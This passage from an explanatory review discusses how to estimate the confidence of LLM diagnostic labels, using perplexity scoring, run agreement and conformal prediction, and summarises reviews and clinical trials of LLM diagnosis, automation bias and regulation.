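Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, tested whether a second model's token probabilities could identify correct diagnoses. They took 392 case reports and the lists of ten possible diagnoses that GPT-4, Bard and LLaMA 2 had produced for them in 2023. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read each case and scored every diagnosis on its list:

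perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | case, earlier tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens in the diagnosis. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a low value means the diagnosis was easy to predict from the case.

Correct diagnoses had a median perplexity of 43.3 and wrong ones 133.3, and the AUROC was 0.666.

The correct diagnosis scored better than the average wrong diagnosis in 88–91% of the lists that contained a correct one, the study's most favourable figure. However, a few very high scores inflate the wrong diagnoses' average, which makes it easy to beat. The correct diagnosis beat every wrong one in only 24–25% of those lists. Random ordering would put it first in about 10%, so the score carries some information, but too little to choose a diagnosis.

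Reordering GPT-4's lists by perplexity would have made them worse. GPT-4 put the correct diagnosis first in 214 of the 340 lists that contained it (63%), while ranking by perplexity put it first in 82 (24%). A larger scoring model might do better. The researchers did not test how the diagnoses scored when paired with other patients' cases, so some of the signal may come from diagnoses whose names are easy to predict for any patient.

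### Agreement across runs

A program can also repeat the prompt and use the share of runs that return the most common label as a confidence score. This needs no access to token probabilities, but it works only for models whose answers vary. Many newer models nearly always repeat their answers, so most cases would score 1 and no cut-off could separate correct answers from wrong ones. Rewording the prompt or reordering the options between runs makes the test stricter, but agreement still would not show that the transcript contains enough evidence for the label.

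### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction offers something that the other methods lack, a mathematical guarantee. Instead of one label, it returns a set of labels that contains the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect n patients whose correct labels are known.
2. For each patient, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
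3. Sort these values and find the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. For a new patient, return every label for which 1 minus its probability is no greater than that value.

With 99 patients and α = 0.10, the program uses the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.70, the program returns every label with a probability of at least 0.30. The choir transcript, with probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, gets both labels, which amounts to an abstention. A transcript with probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15 gets only the label with a probability of 0.85.

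The set will contain the correct label at least 90% of the time on average, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated. This requires the new patient to be exchangeable with the labelled ones, roughly meaning that they all come from the same population and that the clinic recorded them in the same way. The guarantee no longer holds if a clinic calibrates the method on full interviews and then applies it to short telephone calls.

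The guarantee also applies only to patients overall, not to each diagnostic group. If 10% of patients have depression, the method could include the correct label for 95% of the people without depression and only 45% of those with it, and still reach 90% overall. A developer can calibrate each group separately, but this requires enough labelled patients in every group.

The 90% also includes patients who get both labels, for whom the set cannot be wrong. If half the patients get both labels and the other half get one, all the errors fall in the second half. An overall error rate of 10% then means 20% of the single labels are wrong.

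The guarantee applies to the reference labels used for calibration. If those came from a questionnaire, the set will contain the questionnaire's label 90% of the time, but that label may differ from a clinician's diagnosis.

### Confidence that stays high when evidence is missing

A confidence threshold withholds an unsupported label only if the missing evidence lowers the confidence score. Suppose a model labels 800 complete transcripts with 90% accuracy and 200 transcripts that never mention mood with 50% accuracy. It makes 80 errors in the first group and 100 in the second. If it gives every label a confidence of 0.90, a cut-off of 0.8 withholds none of the 180 incorrect labels.

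Calibrating the model's average confidence would not fix this. Its overall accuracy is 82%, so a developer could lower every score from 0.90 to 0.82, but every case would still pass the cut-off. If the score instead fell to 0.50 whenever mood was missing, the same cut-off would withhold those 200 transcripts. The classifier would then make 80 errors in 800 labels, but it would also withhold 100 correct guesses.

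Conformal prediction has the same weakness. If the scores do not distinguish the two groups, its prediction sets may contain the correct label 90% of the time overall but far less often for patients whose transcripts omit mood.

A forced choice can hide the problem further because, with only two permitted labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5, even if "cannot tell" was the most probable answer before masking. A program could record Z, the total probability of the permitted labels before masking, and treat a low value as a warning. In the example at the start of this section, Z was 0.40. But *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) notes that Z can also be low because the model would otherwise have answered in a sentence, so a low value does not always indicate doubt about the patient.

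A developer can test a confidence score by deleting the patient's answers about mood from complete transcripts and running the classifier on both versions. If the score barely changes when the facts needed to decide a label are missing, no cut-off will reliably withhold that label.

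## Reviews of the literature and evidence from real use

Most experiments on LLM diagnosis use written cases, examination questions or stored transcripts. In a clinic, patients describe their symptoms in their own words, and a doctor may or may not read the model's answer. Literature reviews can show how many studies came close to those conditions, and a few recent trials have measured what happens under such conditions.

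### What the reviews counted

Bleuze and colleagues searched five databases in January 2025 for studies that used LLMs to detect mental health conditions in real text. They screened 2,472 papers and included 201, of which 164 (81.6%) mentioned something related to bias or clinical usefulness.

Far fewer papers tested for either. The reviewers counted any relevant statement, including acknowledgements of bias and claims that a method had removed it. Sixty papers discussed class imbalance, where one label is much more common than another in the data. Only 13 mentioned bias within the model itself, and 5 mentioned fairness between groups. Only 43 gave any demographic information about the people whose words they analysed, and without it nobody can check whether a classifier works equally well for men and women.

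None of the papers that Bleuze and colleagues reviewed described a rigorous validation in a realistic clinical setting, and the reviewers knew of no system from those papers that was used in routine mental health care. But the review mostly covers older models. BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers usually train further on labelled examples, appeared in 124 papers, while GPT-4 appeared in only 10.

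The mixture of models also makes headline accuracies hard to interpret. Triantafyllidis, Segkouli and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Cardiovascular Disease, Cancer, and Mental Disorders*, combined five earlier reviews and found accuracies from 50% to 97% for detecting depression. The highest figures came from BERT and related models, on material that ranged from tweets to clinical interviews, so they are weak evidence of how accurate an LLM is when it receives only a prompt.

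### Pooled accuracy and its uncertainty

*Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* (Johnson, 2026) reviews general-purpose LLMs without extra training, which are closer to the standalone classifier. It includes 66 studies from a literature search up to March 2026. Of these, 37 used invented cases or simulations, 22 used existing data and 7 collected data live. At most about 44% therefore involved real patients, and the true share is probably lower because the live studies included exercises such as role-play training for suicide prevention.

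Only 8 of the 29 studies on screening and diagnosis reported results similar enough to pool. The table shows the pooled estimates, with 95% prediction intervals in brackets. A prediction interval is the expected range for the result of a new, similar study.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 (0.02–1.00) | 0.77 (0.10–0.99) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 (0.00–1.00) | 0.96 (0.95–0.96) |
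| GPT-3 | 0.61 (0.10–0.96) | 0.94 (0.87–0.96) |

A clinic that adopted GPT-4 on the strength of its pooled sensitivity could find that it detected almost everybody with the condition or almost nobody. (The narrow interval for GPT-3.5's specificity is doubtful, because the same analysis found large differences between the studies behind it.)

The intervals are wide partly because each model had only four or five estimates and partly because the studies measured different things. Johnson pooled results for depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress and suicide risk, with reference labels that ranged from questionnaire scores to psychiatrists' diagnoses. The three models were also tested in different sets of studies, so the table cannot show that GPT-4 raises more false alarms than GPT-3.5.

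Johnson judged the certainty of the evidence to be low for every task except documentation and monitoring, where it was moderate. Of the 48 non-randomised studies, 21 did not show that their participants represented the patients of interest, though the individual studies were mostly sound in other respects. Johnson concluded that the evidence cannot support routine unsupervised use for diagnosis.

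### Diagnoses for patients in care

Studies outside psychiatry have gone further in testing LLMs on patients' cases. In April 2026, researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center published a study comparing an LLM with doctors on real emergency department cases. The team gave the model the records without cleaning them up, and it matched or beat attending physicians at the early decision points, according to Scientific Frontline's *Study Suggests AI Is Good Enough at Diagnosing Complex Medical Cases* (2026).

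This is good evidence that a strong model can perform well despite untidy records. But Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) notes that the model used only text, and the researchers said their results did not show it was ready to practise autonomously.

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that had to collect the patient's history itself. AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5, interviewed 100 patients by text before their urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. It asked questions to fill gaps in the history, then listed possible diagnoses. Eight weeks after each appointment, doctors established the final diagnosis from the patient's chart.

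For the 98 patients who attended their appointments, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, or one very close to it, 90% of the time. Its first diagnosis was right for 55 patients (56%). The 56% figure is the relevant one for a standalone classifier, which returns only one label, although many of these patients had not yet had the tests needed to establish a diagnosis.

Even these figures may somewhat overstate AMIE's accuracy. The treating clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and 52 of the final diagnoses were not based on a diagnostic test. If a clinician accepted a suggestion from the list and wrote it in the chart, the study would count AMIE as correct. A silent trial avoids this problem by running the model on live cases and hiding its answers from the people providing care.

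A doctor watched all 100 conversations and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Supervisors stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come.

The study excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them, even in simulations. One patient with such a complaint started a conversation anyway, and another turned out to have a pregnancy-related concern, which was also excluded. In both cases, the reason recorded for the appointment differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. A classifier given only the booking note would have started from the wrong problem.

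### What people leave out

AMIE's questions drew out details that patients might not have volunteered. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when members of the public decide what to tell a chatbot. The Oxford-led team gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios of common medical problems and asked them to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

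The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, as a control, whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often each model named at least one relevant condition.

| Model | Given the full scenario | In conversation with a participant |
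|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants' own final answers were even worse. Those who used an LLM named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than the control group. The groups chose the right level of care about equally well.

For a standalone classifier, the drop within the table matters more than the participants' final answers, because no user would choose among its suggestions. Missing information probably explains part of the drop. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with an incomplete description. In 7 of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or in reply to a question from the model. Other participants asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which did little to prompt the model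 to list other conditions.

These omissions differ from the ones researchers design. Machcha and colleagues, for example, deleted the most informative fact from an examination question and left the rest in clear medical language. A person describing symptoms may omit several facts at once, often because they seem unimportant, and may describe the others vaguely or suggest a cause. Somebody with a sudden, severe headache might write only "bad headache, probably stress", which leaves out the sudden onset and gives the model a misleading explanation.

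People can also add facts they first left out. An experiment that deletes facts from a fixed text may therefore exaggerate the problem for a chatbot that asks good questions. It is a better guide to how a classifier performs when it receives one finished message.

Simulated patients were a poor substitute for people. When Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play the participants, it identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult. The human participants were not ill and had the full description of the scenario in front of them, whereas a patient has to notice and remember symptoms, possibly while frightened or in pain.

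The conversations took place in 2024, and newer models may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect later models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit.

### Whether clinicians catch wrong labels

Having a clinician check each label is an effective safeguard only if the clinician reads the output and can recognise a mistake. In the AMIE study, clinicians completed 60 surveys about their appointments and reported in 16 (27%) that they had not had a chance to review the transcript or summary beforehand.

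Clinicians who read a wrong suggestion may adopt it, a tendency known as automation bias. To measure this, researchers need to know how often clinicians would have made the same mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports an experiment designed to find this out, in which thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients who had difficult conditions. An assistant based on GPT-4o produced suggestions in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some.

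When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its error in 55.8% of consultations where its suggestions were visible and 38.8% where they were hidden. Doctors would therefore have made many of these errors without seeing the suggestions. The 17-point difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment suggests automation bias but does not establish it.

The assistant also helped doctors, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The comparison somewhat favours the assistant because the unaided doctors could not look anything up. The company that makes the assistant is also among the authors' listed affiliations.

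Two other experiments found clearer harm from wrong advice:

- NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those whose GPT-4o advice contained deliberately inserted errors had significantly lower diagnostic reasoning scores than those who received error-free advice. Training did not fully protect them.
- *Augmentation or erosion*, a review, summarises a study in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which gave the readers reason to trust the system.

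The mammogram study did not use an LLM, and its readers saw wrong suggestions in 12 of the remaining 40 cases, which may be a higher rate than a deployed product would produce. Its results still show that expertise only partly protects readers from being misled.

Clinicians can also ignore good advice. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some of their 50 physicians access to GPT-4. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, those physicians had a median score of 76%, against 74% for physicians using conventional resources. The LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians using conventional resources. A reviewer can therefore remove correct labels as well as wrong ones, and a service that adds clinician review needs to count both kinds of removal.

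*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in routine care in which patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. The researchers tested whether a program could identify from the doctors' notes which patients had used the chatbot, and it did little better than chance. This makes it unlikely that doctors copied the chatbot's output wholesale, but it doesn't rule out that they adopted a few wrong suggestions, because a handful of altered diagnoses would barely change the notes as a whole.

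### A trial in Kenyan clinics

The largest of these trials followed patients after they went home. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. Clinical officers hold a three-year diploma and provide much of the country's primary care. The assistant read their notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

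The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the assisted group and 2.0% of the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial showed no clear benefit and suggests that a large one is unlikely. However, expert reviewers found that the assisted officers recorded appropriate diagnoses more often.

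Experts also reviewed 1,000 outputs that came with a red alert. They rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 716 cases. At most 82 of those could have involved advice that was neutral or unsafe, so at least 634 involved advice that the experts had rated as safe. The officers probably failed to act on good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. Only 42 of the reviewed outputs were unsafe or inappropriate, too few to measure precisely how well the officers' review worked as a safeguard.

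### Regulation and use without review

Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that the assistant fell outside its oversight. Users of the assistant kept control of every diagnosis, so the decision does not indicate how the board would treat an LLM whose label is final.

European regulators have cleared an LLM called Prof. Valmed for medical diagnosis, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). In a randomized trial on rheumatic diseases, using it saved time but did not improve accuracy. Whether it may diagnose without clinician review depends on the use for which the manufacturer obtained clearance. The clearance is not a general position on whether LLMs may diagnose without that review.

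None of these trials let an LLM's label determine a real patient's care without a clinician. They therefore cannot show how often such a system would harm patients, or whether it would do better than the care available to people who cannot see a doctor. People may already rely on LLMs in this way. Bean and colleagues cite surveys in which one in six American adults consulted a chatbot for health information at least once a month. Usually, nobody recorded whether the answer was right.

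A service that used a classifier without review could also overlook its errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 people screened for depression, the classifier labelled 350 "depressed", and 80 of them had the condition. If the service interviewed only those 350, it would discover the 270 false alarms but none of the 20 people with depression whom the classifier had labelled "not depressed". To find any of them, the service would have to interview some of the other 650. A random sample of 65 would include only about two of the 20, so the service would need several hundred interviews to estimate the number of missed cases reliably.
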